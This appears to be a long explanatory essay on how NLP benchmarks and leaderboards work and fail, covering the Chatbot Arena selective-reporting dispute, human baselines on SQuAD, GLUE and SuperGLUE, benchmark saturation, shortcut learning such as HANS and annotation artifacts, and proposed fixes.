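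Extra columns can also mislead. SuperGLUE reports a test for gender bias that does not count towards the rank. Its examples come in pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and the "gender parity score" is the percentage of pairs for which the system gives the same answer to both. BERT scored 97.8 but got only 51.7% of the answers right, about what guessing would achieve. A system that always gives the same answer would have perfect parity, so Wang and colleagues warn against reading the parity score without the accuracy.

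### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, in 2023, and it became the best-known ranking of language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, so the ranking needs no fixed questions or labels.

A plain percentage of wins would favor models that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the scores that best explain all the votes together. Leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their scores s:

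P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 52%. Two models can be ranked even if voters never compared them directly, as long as enough other comparisons connect them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million of these contests and found that some developers tested several private, unnamed versions of a model at once and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google. According to the paper's conference version, Meta then released a model that took second place.

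Any score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so when a developer keeps only the highest of many scores, luck has probably inflated it. To show this, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

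LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the two scores do not conflict. That is correct, but a developer can still exploit the margin of error by choosing the best of many scores. The margins were about 21 points either way, so if a developer submitted 27 identical copies, the highest score would on average be about 22 points too high.

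The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that such numbers depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says the advantage fades as new votes arrive after release. When each version gets thousands of votes, LMArena's smaller figure is a more plausible estimate of the gain from luck alone.

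New votes cannot correct for a model version built to please Arena's voters. In April 2025, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the version that Meta had released to the public, and TechCrunch reported that it ranked 32nd.

The operators argue that helping developers find their best model is good, and that any large gain has to come from a better model. Willison found their first public response disappointing because it did not address the main point, that developers could keep the highest score and quietly withdraw the rest. The public could also have learned something from the withdrawn scores about how reliably each company makes good models.

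Singh and colleagues also complain about access to data. Developers see the requests that visitors send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They fine-tuned a model on mixtures of the same total size but with different shares of Arena data. When that share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. The result is still good evidence that a developer can train for this style of question.

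Most of the two sides' apparent disagreement about how much of the data went to open models also comes from definitions. LMArena puts the share at 40.9% and says its critics put it at 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose share Singh and colleagues themselves put at 8.9%. Adding the 29.7% they report for models whose weights are public brings their total to 38.6%.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. LMArena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit private versions, and that Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025.

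The operators have since adopted some of the critics' proposals. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's rules as of April 2026, describes a public list of retired models. Arena now marks scores based on pre-release votes as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, and a developer who wants an early listing must confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested. But developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw them, and the rules set no fixed limit on the number. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published.

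### Who keeps the rankings in 2026

For years, researchers used Papers with Code to find the best published result on a benchmark. The website linked papers to their software and kept a leaderboard for each combination of task, dataset and metric. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) records that Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025. The address now leads to a page of popular papers at Hugging Face, and the leaderboards are gone. Codesota hopes to replace the site, so it has a reason to stress the loss.

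Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, is also trying to revive it. He uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards, and checks the results himself. This could cover far more papers than volunteers could, but a table compiled from papers includes only the results that researchers chose to report. GLUE's server, by contrast, scores every entry itself.

Companies now run some of the most influential rankings. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part of their procedure. Its examples include Chatbot Arena and Scale AI, a company that keeps its test questions private. Chatbot Arena has published its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work.

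Arena has also become a large business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). If the developers it ranks are also its customers, Arena has a financial reason to keep them satisfied that TREC's government organizers lack. Its publicity policy is also nearly the opposite of TREC's. A developer who wants a score listed before a model's general release has to announce the early access publicly, for example in a blog post.

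Arena's operators can also change how they calculate a ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a change on October 12, 2026, to a score for how well AI agents handle failed computer commands. Arena had used simple rules that counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors, so it replaced the rules with a language model as judge.

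## Human baselines and solved benchmarks

A leaderboard only ranks systems against each other. Benchmark makers also publish a weak baseline and a human baseline so that readers can judge whether even the best system is any good.

SQuAD 2.0, the version with unanswerable questions, shows why a benchmark needs a trivial baseline as well as a human one. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced it and reported 66.3 F1 for the best system tested and 89.5 for people. Nearly half of the test questions have no answer in the passage, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9. The best system had covered only 43% of the distance from that score to the human one, even though its F1 was about three quarters of the human F1.

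The human score also shows that a task is possible. For about a year, no system on GLUE's leaderboard could do better on WNLI, the small pronoun task, than always giving the most common answer, and several papers explained their poor results by arguing that the task must be broken. People then scored 95.9% on it, which showed that the test questions could be answered, although the data did have a fault, as the makers later explained.

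Comparing systems with people can also show builders where to look for improvements. In the first SQuAD paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues broke the scores down by answer type. Their system trailed people by 22 F1 points when the answer was a date and 51 points when it was a verb phrase.

### One worker's answer on SQuAD

Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated the human score for SQuAD from answers they had already collected, at least three for every test question. They treated the second answer to each question as if a system had submitted it and scored it against the others, which gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8 F1. Most of the lost points came from workers who marked a slightly longer or shorter phrase than the others.

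This procedure probably understates what people can do. It measures one worker at a time, at a recommended pace of 24 seconds per question, with no feedback on what kind of answer counts as correct. It also compares the human answer with one fewer reference answer than a system's answer.

The SQuAD leaderboard lists a higher human score than the paper, 91.2 F1. The paper used version 1.0 of the data, while the leaderboard uses version 1.1, a cleaned release. According to Miller and colleagues, who repeated the cleaning for their own test sets, it made the spacing in answers consistent and removed malformed answers. Version 1.1 has fewer than a hundred fewer questions, and the leading outside system scored about the same on both versions.

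The human score presumably rose more because of how it was calculated. A malformed answer has little effect on scores when it is one of several references, because the program keeps the best match, but it loses points when it is scored as the human prediction.

Miller and colleagues' own score, after practice, was higher still at 95.1. Stanford University's leaderboard dates each entry, so we can see when systems passed each of these human scores:

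| Human score (F1) | Procedure | First system above it |
|---|---|---|
| 86.8 | one worker's answer, version 1.0 | November 2017 |
| 91.2 | one worker's answer, version 1.1 | September 2018 |
| 95.1 | researchers with practice, development questions | April 2020 |

The choice of procedure moves the date by almost two and a half years, and the choice of metric also affects it. A system passed the leaderboard's human score on exact match in January 2018, nearly nine months before any system did so on F1.

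### GLUE's workers and their 20 examples

Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured the first overall human score on GLUE in *Human vs. Muppet*, about a year after the benchmark's release. They hired non-expert online workers and gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. Workers had to get at least 65% of the practice examples right to continue. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items per task, and on most tasks the majority label counted as the human answer. The average human score over the nine tasks was 87.1.

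BERT scored 80.5 overall but beat the workers on three tasks. On QQP, the task about pairs of Quora questions, BERT got 89.3% right and the workers got 80.4%. BERT had been trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the labels, so some of BERT's lead probably came from having learned the labellers' conventions better than the workers had.

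With only 500 training examples per task, BERT's overall score fell to 68.5, and its QQP score dropped below the workers' score. People needed far fewer examples than BERT to learn these tasks.

The human score would have been higher with different test items or different people. On items where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, though this comparison favors people somewhat because it includes only items they agreed on. On CoLA, the grammar task, the workers scored 66.4, while five doctoral students in linguistics had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. The best model at the time scored 65.4, one point below the workers and about six below the linguistics students.

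### SuperGLUE's mixed average

SuperGLUE's human score of 89.8 is the average of eight results that several teams obtained in different ways. For four tasks, Wang and colleagues hired and trained workers, then took the majority of five answers on each of 100 test items. They took the other four results from earlier studies. In the study of WiC, the task about word senses, annotators who were not dictionary experts each labelled their own set of items, and the average of their individual scores was 80%.

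These details matter because Microsoft's DeBERTa, which scored 90.3, beat the human average by only half a point. If people had scored 84% on WiC instead of 80%, as they might have if several annotators had voted on each answer, the two averages would have been equal.

### Are these comparisons fair?

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues argue in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) that such results do not support claims that systems are better than people at language tasks. In their view, the most glaring problem is that systems and people were tested on different items. On most SuperGLUE tasks, systems answered the whole test set, while people answered only a sample. For BoolQ, a yes-or-no task, that sample was 3% of the test set.

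A random sample makes the human score less precise but does not favor either side, so this objection seems weaker than they suggest. Still, with 100 items and 89% accuracy, the margin of error is about 6 points, and the best system they list led people on BoolQ by only 3.4 points.

Wrong labels are more damaging, because they can lower the human score without lowering a system's score. In one BoolQ example, the passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is labeled "true". In an example from MultiRC, another reading task, "mass of the object" is labeled correct and "the object's mass" incorrect. A careful reader will lose points on such items, while a system may have learned patterns in the training data that happen to predict the label.

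Pay also varied, from $3.60 an hour for one SuperGLUE task to $23.75 for the tasks that SuperGLUE's makers tested themselves. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced some human scores. That is plausible, but measuring the effect would require an experiment with different rates of pay.

They also point out that researchers in other areas of AI have chosen much stronger opponents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whereas "human performance" on a language benchmark usually means the performance of online workers after a few minutes of training.

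Declerck and colleagues accept that these flaws don't show that people were still better than the systems. They recommend that benchmark makers train and motivate the people they test, describe who they were, and publish each person's answers. Other researchers could then recalculate the human score with a different voting rule.

### When systems passed the human scores

By the makers' own human baselines and Nangia and Bowman's for GLUE, systems passed people on all four benchmarks in less than three years:

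| Benchmark | Human score | System's score | Date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.22 | 91.68 | September 2018 | about 25 months |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.45 | 89.47 | March 2019 | about 10 months |
| GLUE | 87.1 | 88.4 | by early July 2019 | a little over a year |
| SuperGLUE | 89.8 | 90.3 | by January 2021 | about 20 months |

The times for SQuAD come from Stanford's annual AI Index (2021), which counts from the first systems on the leaderboard. The lead on SQuAD 2.0 was 0.02 points, or about two of the 8,862 test questions. On GLUE, the leading system beat people on only four of the nine tasks.

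Wang and colleagues report that in mid-2019, systems had passed people on GLUE's main score but reached only 0.42 on its expert-written diagnostic set, where people scored 0.80. The original baseline had scored 0.28 on this set, so more than two thirds of the gap between it and people remained.

Systems had become better at double negation, but they performed at or below chance on some other features. One was "downward monotonicity", where a word such as "no" reverses the usual direction of inference. For example, "I have a cat" implies "I have a pet", but "I have no pets" implies "I have no cats".

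Much of this gap later closed. SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic examples but merged two of the three labels, so its scores are not directly comparable with GLUE's. In 2019, Wang and colleagues' best baseline scored 38 out of 100 on this version, and people scored 77. By 2023, one of the leading models had reached 72.9, according to Declerck and colleagues.

### From saturation to a successor

In SQuAD 1.1, the passage always contained the answer, so a system could choose the phrase that seemed to fit the question best without checking whether the passage supported it. The makers used this weakness to create a harder test, SQuAD 2.0, for which they paid workers to write questions that seemed answerable from the passage but were not.

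One passage mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, which it doesn't name. The question asks for the treaty's name, so a system that looks only for the name of a law will probably return the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Questions like this made the benchmark harder at first. One type of system scored 85.8 on the old version and 66.3 on the new one, and the gap between its score and the human score grew from 5.4 points to 23.2.

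When systems had little room left to improve on GLUE, its makers kept two of its tasks, RTE and the pronoun task, for SuperGLUE. People still outscored the best systems on these tasks by about 7 and 6 points, respectively.

Once systems outscored people on SQuAD 2.0, scores rose much more slowly. The best F1 score had climbed 23 points in the first ten months, but it rose only one point, from 92.2 to 93.2, between September 2019 and June 2021. The top ten entries on Stanford's leaderboard are within half a point of each other on both metrics. Card and colleagues estimated that the test set can reliably detect only gains of 0.56 points or more, so the ranking of those ten systems is weak evidence of which is better.

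The remaining room for improvement is also smaller than it looks. When SQuAD 2.0's makers checked 100 questions labeled unanswerable, they found that 7 had an answer. If a similar share of the questions labeled unanswerable in the test set is mislabeled, a perfect reader would lose about 3 points for answering them correctly and score about 97.

Some researchers have tried to avoid this cycle by continually adding new questions. On Dynabench, a platform from 2021, people look at a model's answers and write questions that it gets wrong. This keeps the test difficult, but Declerck and colleagues warn that the questions depend on the weaknesses of whichever model the writers used. Rare cases may also take up too much of the test.

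### How common saturation is

The largest survey of the problem, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott and colleagues, 2022), collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Many quickly approached saturation, and many others were never widely used. Progress on a task often came in sudden, hard-to-predict bursts. When scores stop rising, then, the benchmark may be saturated, few teams may be using it, or the next burst may not have come yet.

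Declerck and colleagues examined eight well-known language benchmarks in 2023 and found that systems outscored people on six. The human baseline had fallen to 8th place on SuperGLUE, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0. People were still 8 points ahead on XTREME, which tests whether a system can apply what it learned in one language to others. They also led by 87% to 54.2% on a set of mathematical word problems, but language models have since become much better at mathematics.

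Some older benchmarks stayed unsolved for longer. The AI Index reports that a contest on answering questions about pictures was five years old in 2020, and its best system that year scored 76.4%, still below the human score of 80.8%.

Newer benchmarks start out much harder, but models improve on them quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a test of very difficult questions from many academic subjects, and the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The two scores are not exactly comparable because the newer model could use tools.

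The same month, the evaluator METR reported that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. On METR's newer and harder tasks, public models now succeed about half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Human baselines for such tasks are expensive. In 27 hours, a worker could answer about 4,000 SQuAD questions at the pace the dataset's makers recommended.

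### What a saturated benchmark is still good for

A saturated benchmark can still distinguish between weaker systems, including small or cheap ones. In September 2023, more than two years after the last record on SQuAD 2.0, a team submitted versions of an older model that used adapters, small added components that allow fine-tuning without changing the whole model. Their scores ranged from 80.3 to 87.0 F1, well below the record but far enough apart to help compare the designs.

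A benchmark that is saturated for one kind of system may still be hard for another. In early 2023, specialized systems scored about 99% on COPA, SuperGLUE's task about causes and effects. ChatGPT, without fine-tuning or solved examples, scored 58.0%, while guessing would score about 50%. Part of that gap may have come from how the evaluators worded the task, but the benchmark could still show that ChatGPT did not match specialized systems under those conditions.

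Researchers can also keep the training data and replace the test. On SQuAD's own test set, the two top systems in Miller and colleagues' experiment scored 95.1 and 94.9. On questions about Amazon reviews, the first scored 81.7 and the second 85.7, while the researchers themselves scored 92.1. The new test showed a four-point difference between systems that had looked equally good, and it again left room for improvement without requiring new training data.

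## Shortcuts, and what a high score does not show

Hiding the test answers keeps a system from memorizing them, but it does not protect against accidental patterns that the training and test data share. The same people usually write both sets under the same instructions, so their habits appear in both. Researchers call it a shortcut when a system learns these habits in training and uses them to answer test questions correctly without the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

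### A word that gives away the label

Researchers built MNLI, which is GLUE's largest task, and SNLI, an older inference dataset, by showing online workers a sentence and asking them to write three more: one that is definitely true if the first is, one that might be true, and one that is definitely not true. One SNLI sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. For the sentence that is definitely not true, a worker wrote, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

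A human reader compares the two sentences and sees that someone who sells sticks takes money for them. A system could get the same label from the word "not" alone. Adding a negation is an easy way to write a contradiction, so negation words are more common in contradictions than in the other sentences.

Suppose a test has 100 sentence pairs for each of the three labels. The second sentence contains a negation word in 10 of the contradiction pairs, but in only 2 of the pairs for each of the other labels. A system that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees such a word gets 10 of these 14 pairs right without reading the first sentence, while random guessing would get about 5 right. This adds less than 2 points to the score on the whole test, but a system can learn thousands of such clues and combine them.

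Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well these clues predict the label by training a simple text classifier on the second sentences alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% of those in MNLI's two test sets. Always giving the most common label would score about 35%.

Most of the clues were weak on their own. In MNLI, none of the five words most typical of contradictions appeared in more than 7.6% of the contradictions. To write a sentence that had to be true, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write one that only might be true, they added reasons and details, which made it longer. The instructions may have caused some of this. For a sentence about two dogs running through a field, their sample answer was "There are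 animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became clues.

The classifier's success does not prove that better systems also ignore the first sentence. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which the classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. On MNLI's first test set, the best of three full inference systems scored 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that researchers had overestimated progress on inference. That seems right, but the score on the hard examples suggests that the system made some use of the first sentence, because the clues in those examples had led the classifier to the wrong label.

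Deleting the easy examples would not solve the problem. If the makers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear only in the other two kinds of pair, so it would become a clue that a pair was not a contradiction.

### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

In SQuAD, often only one sentence in the passage closely resembles the question, so a system can look for that sentence and return a phrase of the right type. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this shortcut by adding a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. One question was "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" They made the new sentence in four steps:

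1. A program replaced key words in the question, here "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign".
2. It picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Online workers corrected the grammar, and other workers rejected any sentence that was still ungrammatical or conflicted with the right answer.

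Jia and Liang tested 16 published systems on 1,000 development questions, adding a distracting sentence to the end of each passage. They tried up to five sentences per question and used the one that lowered the system's score most. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the F1 of Stanford's original feature-based system fell from 50.4 to 23.2.

People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but taking the worst of several results exaggerates the effect, because everyone makes occasional mistakes. With one randomly chosen sentence per question, people lost only 3.4 points, while the systems lost about 29.

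The added sentences also changed the ranking. The system with the best ordinary score dropped from 81.1 to 39.4, while another dropped only from 78.5 to 46.6.

### HANS and the word-overlap rule

Another shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that fit this rule and 261 that contradict it, so a system that followed it would be right on 89% of these pairs.

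They then built HANS, a test on which the rule is wrong half the time. A program made its 30,000 examples by filling in 30 sentence patterns. They cover three versions of the rule:

- The second sentence reuses words in any order. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor."
- The second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced."
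- The second sentence is a complete clause of the first. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept."

McCoy and colleagues used HANS to test four systems trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four nearly always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. When it did not follow, they mostly scored below 10%, and BERT scored 0% when the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom. On a sample of HANS, online workers scored 76% and linguists scored 97%. The workers did about equally well whichever answer was correct, so they were probably not relying on the same rule as the systems.

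Other tests had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data for its errors on HANS. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI's training set, most of the systems did very well on HANS, and BERT's MNLI score hardly changed. But BERT could also learn new shortcuts from the added examples. In one experiment, the added passive sentences never implied the sentences they were paired with, and BERT then failed every passive example in which the second sentence did follow from the first.

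### How later models do

Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI still gives much the same result. In *UNMASK* (2026), the fine-tuned model scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on HANS examples in which the second sentence reuses words from the first in a different order but does not follow from it. A method that finds suspected shortcuts and trains the model to avoid them raised the score on those examples to 54.3%, though results varied widely between training runs.

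Large language models differ greatly from each other. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave several of them HANS examples, either with no solved examples or with three from MNLI. These are the percentages they got right when the second sentence did not follow:

| Model | Solved examples | Same words, any order | Unbroken stretch | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
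| GPT-4 | none | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | three | 99.3 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | none | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | three | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

GPT-4 also got over 90% right when the second sentence did follow, so it was not rejecting every pair. When given three solved examples, Llama 2 behaved almost exactly as the word-overlap rule predicts.

Yuan and colleagues also added irrelevant phrases such as "and green is not red" to the second sentences of MNLI examples, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. An earlier experiment suggests that the negation shortcut may explain only part of this drop. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, found that BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 57.3% with "and false is not true", and almost as far, to 61.2%, with "and true is true".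 Most of BERT's drop therefore seems to come from the odd ending rather than the word "not".

Distracting sentences still cause errors. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026), ELECTRA, a fairly small model from 2020, lost about 17 points of exact match on Jia and Liang's test. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points when researchers added four misleading paragraphs to questions that require several facts. Both tests deliberately try to mislead the model, whereas naturally occurring changes to SQuAD passages altered most language models' scores by only about 1%, according to *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025).

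The best evidence on newer models comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026). They tested eight language models, including Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on new inference examples based on Wikipedia text from after September 1, 2026, so no model could have trained on them. Two other language models wrote the second sentence of each example. For 168 examples they imitated MNLI's style, and for 148 they were told to avoid the best-known clues. Volunteers checked the labels.

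The researchers then deleted all nouns, which often leaves a human reader unable to tell what the right label is. They measured how much of its performance above chance each model kept:

R = 100 · (score after deletion − chance) / (original score − chance)

With three labels, chance is about 33%, so a model that falls from 93% to 63% keeps half of its margin above chance. The models kept 50–75% of that margin on the MNLI-style examples and 37–57% on the others. When the researchers instead left in only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", every model tested this way kept less on the MNLI-style examples.

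The models evidently use the clues when they are available. But with the sentences intact, they also correctly classified 93–98% of the examples that lacked the known clues, so they don't depend on them. A model could therefore get a high MNLI score by either method. Most examples had only one volunteer labeller, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, so the comparison between the two styles is more reliable than the exact figures.

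Models can also answer questions without reading the passage, by using information they learned in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, and models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance.

### From a score to "language understanding"

BERT really did get about 84% of MNLI's examples right, but that supports a narrower conclusion than people might draw from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a method from educational testing, called the validity argument, to work out what a score can support. It divides the reasoning into steps and states what each one assumes. For BERT and MNLI, the steps are:

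1. From the score to similar data. BERT should do about as well on new examples made in the same way. This needs only the usual statistical conditions, such as test examples that are independent of the system. A shortcut does not break this step, because new examples made in the same way contain the same clues.
2. From similar data to other datasets. This also assumes that performance holds up when the text or the form of the question changes, and that a score on one metric is informative about others. Here the argument fails for BERT, which scored 52.4% on HANS overall in *UNMASK*, close to guessing.
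3. From other datasets to the ability itself. This assumes that the task captures the essential parts of the ability, that the examples cover its range, and that the metric rewards what matters. More test scores cannot settle this without an argument about what understanding language involves.

If one step fails, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the conclusion until the evidence supports it. For ImageNet, they narrow it from a claim about exact scores to one about rankings.

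The second step is also uncertain for large language models. When researchers reworded the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, 28 of 34 models did worse, according to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025).

### The objection to "general" benchmarks

The third step is hardest for a benchmark that is supposed to measure a general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, alludes in its title to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite set of tasks can stand for general ability, just as no museum can hold everything. They think benchmarks are suited to specific, well-described tasks.

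Ten thousand questions can represent an unlimited supply if they are drawn from it at random. But nobody can draw tasks at random from "language understanding", because there is no agreed list of what it includes. GLUE consists of tasks that researchers already worked on, and SuperGLUE leaves out some candidate tasks for licensing reasons. A high average shows that a system does well on the chosen tasks, but it is hard to say how much it shows about others.

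Defenders of benchmarks can accept this and still argue that a benchmark can guide the development of methods without measuring understanding, because it only has to rank better methods above worse ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that one of the researchers behind ImageNot and a colleague make this argument for ImageNet.

In language, the evidence for this reply is mixed. BERT beat the three older systems in the HANS study on MNLI, and also in tests of two of the three versions of the overlap rule. But the leading SQuAD system lost its lead when Jia and Liang added distracting sentences. Even where rankings hold, some users need more information. A company that wants a system to read contracts needs to know whether it will confuse who pays whom, and the company can't learn that from a leaderboard ranking.

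### Proposed repairs

Samuel Bowman, one of GLUE's makers, and George Dahl of Google proposed four criteria in 2021, in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*:

- A system that scores well should really be good at the task, at least on the kind of text that the benchmark covers.
- The labels should be correct and unambiguous.
- The test should be large enough to detect the improvements that researchers still hope to make.
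- The benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and give teams no incentive to build biased systems.

They judged that most benchmarks of the time failed these criteria. They also doubted that tests designed to defeat current models would solve the problem. Such tests guarantee low scores but can obscure which abilities the models lack.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a test of this kind, ANLI, and Dynabench later extended the approach to other tasks. People write examples that fool the current model, and others check the labels. The researchers then train a new model on the examples and start another round.

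On ANLI, this left fewer clues but made the test extremely hard at first. A strong model of the time trained on ANLI got 43.3% right in the second round and 43.0% in the third. A version that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 42.6% and 41.5%, so the test barely distinguished a model that could compare the sentences from one that could not.

ANLI became more useful as models improved. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that none of six models exceeded 70% on the third round. The eight models in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) averaged between 51% and 78% over the three rounds, so ANLI still separates them well. Models have much less room to improve on MNLI. Madaan and colleagues checked 40 apparent mistakes that Llama 3.1 405B made on it, and in every case the right label was open to interpretation.

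Repeated rounds do not guarantee continued progress. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, by Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt (2022), proves that when researchers alternate between collecting a model's errors and training a new model, performance improves at first but can stall after three rounds. Wrong labels make the outcome worse. A more complicated design guarantees more progress but is considerably harder to run.

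The proof shows only that progress can stall, and an experiment published in 2022 was more encouraging. Eric Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds on a small set of passages. On a test curated by experts, models trained on the resulting examples made 26% fewer errors than models trained on examples that people wrote without trying to fool a model.

### Do current benchmarks measure what they name?

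*Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reports a review in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or safety, but had no clear or widely accepted definition of it. Without a definition, nobody can check whether the chosen tasks cover the ability, so the third step of the validity argument cannot begin. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

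Freiesleben and Zezulka draw two further warnings from the testing of people. A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant. The second fault is especially hard to detect because the irrelevant factor may raise or lower scores. The multiple-choice experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues seems to be an example of this fault, because the newer models' lead nearly vanished when the prompt did not list the options.

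For inference benchmarks, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that researchers who test how well models cope with altered sentences also report how much a classifier can get right from only the second sentence of each pair. This takes little effort to check. Where possible, researchers should also use examples written after the models' training data were collected.

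## How a shared score changes the way researchers work

Even a benchmark that measures understanding badly could speed up research, if researchers work more effectively because it exists. In *50 Years of Data Science*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2017) makes the strong claim that the "secret sauce" of machine learning is a research culture built around prediction, combined with the "common task framework", the linguist Mark Liberman's name for the arrangement behind benchmarks such as SQuAD. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, quotes Donoho as saying that machine learning has succeeded essentially in the fields that used the framework systematically.

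That pattern could have another cause. Tasks with clear right answers are easier to turn into benchmarks and probably easier for machines to learn. The claim that benchmarks speed up research is more convincing if we can explain how a shared score does this and check each step of the explanation.

### Free data and code lower the cost of entry

A team that wanted its own version of SQuAD would have to design the task, then pay workers roughly $14,000 to write the questions. SQuAD is free to download, so a student with an idea about reading comprehension can test it within days and compare the result with published systems.

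Data and code are harder to reuse in some other sciences. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large study in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses could be reproduced.

Liberman thinks easier entry may be one of the most important effects. In the abstract of a 2011 talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, he recalls that DARPA, the US military's research agency, introduced common tasks to guard against fraud. They turned out to be very good at helping researchers communicate.

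If free data matters this much, small and little-known groups should appear near the top of a ranking soon after it opens, not just laboratories that could easily have paid for their own data. The effect has probably weakened since 2016, because data is no longer the main expense. In their history of AI research, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) cite an estimate of $1–2 million for training the largest version of Llama 2. A small group can still fine-tune such a model but can't afford to train a comparable one.

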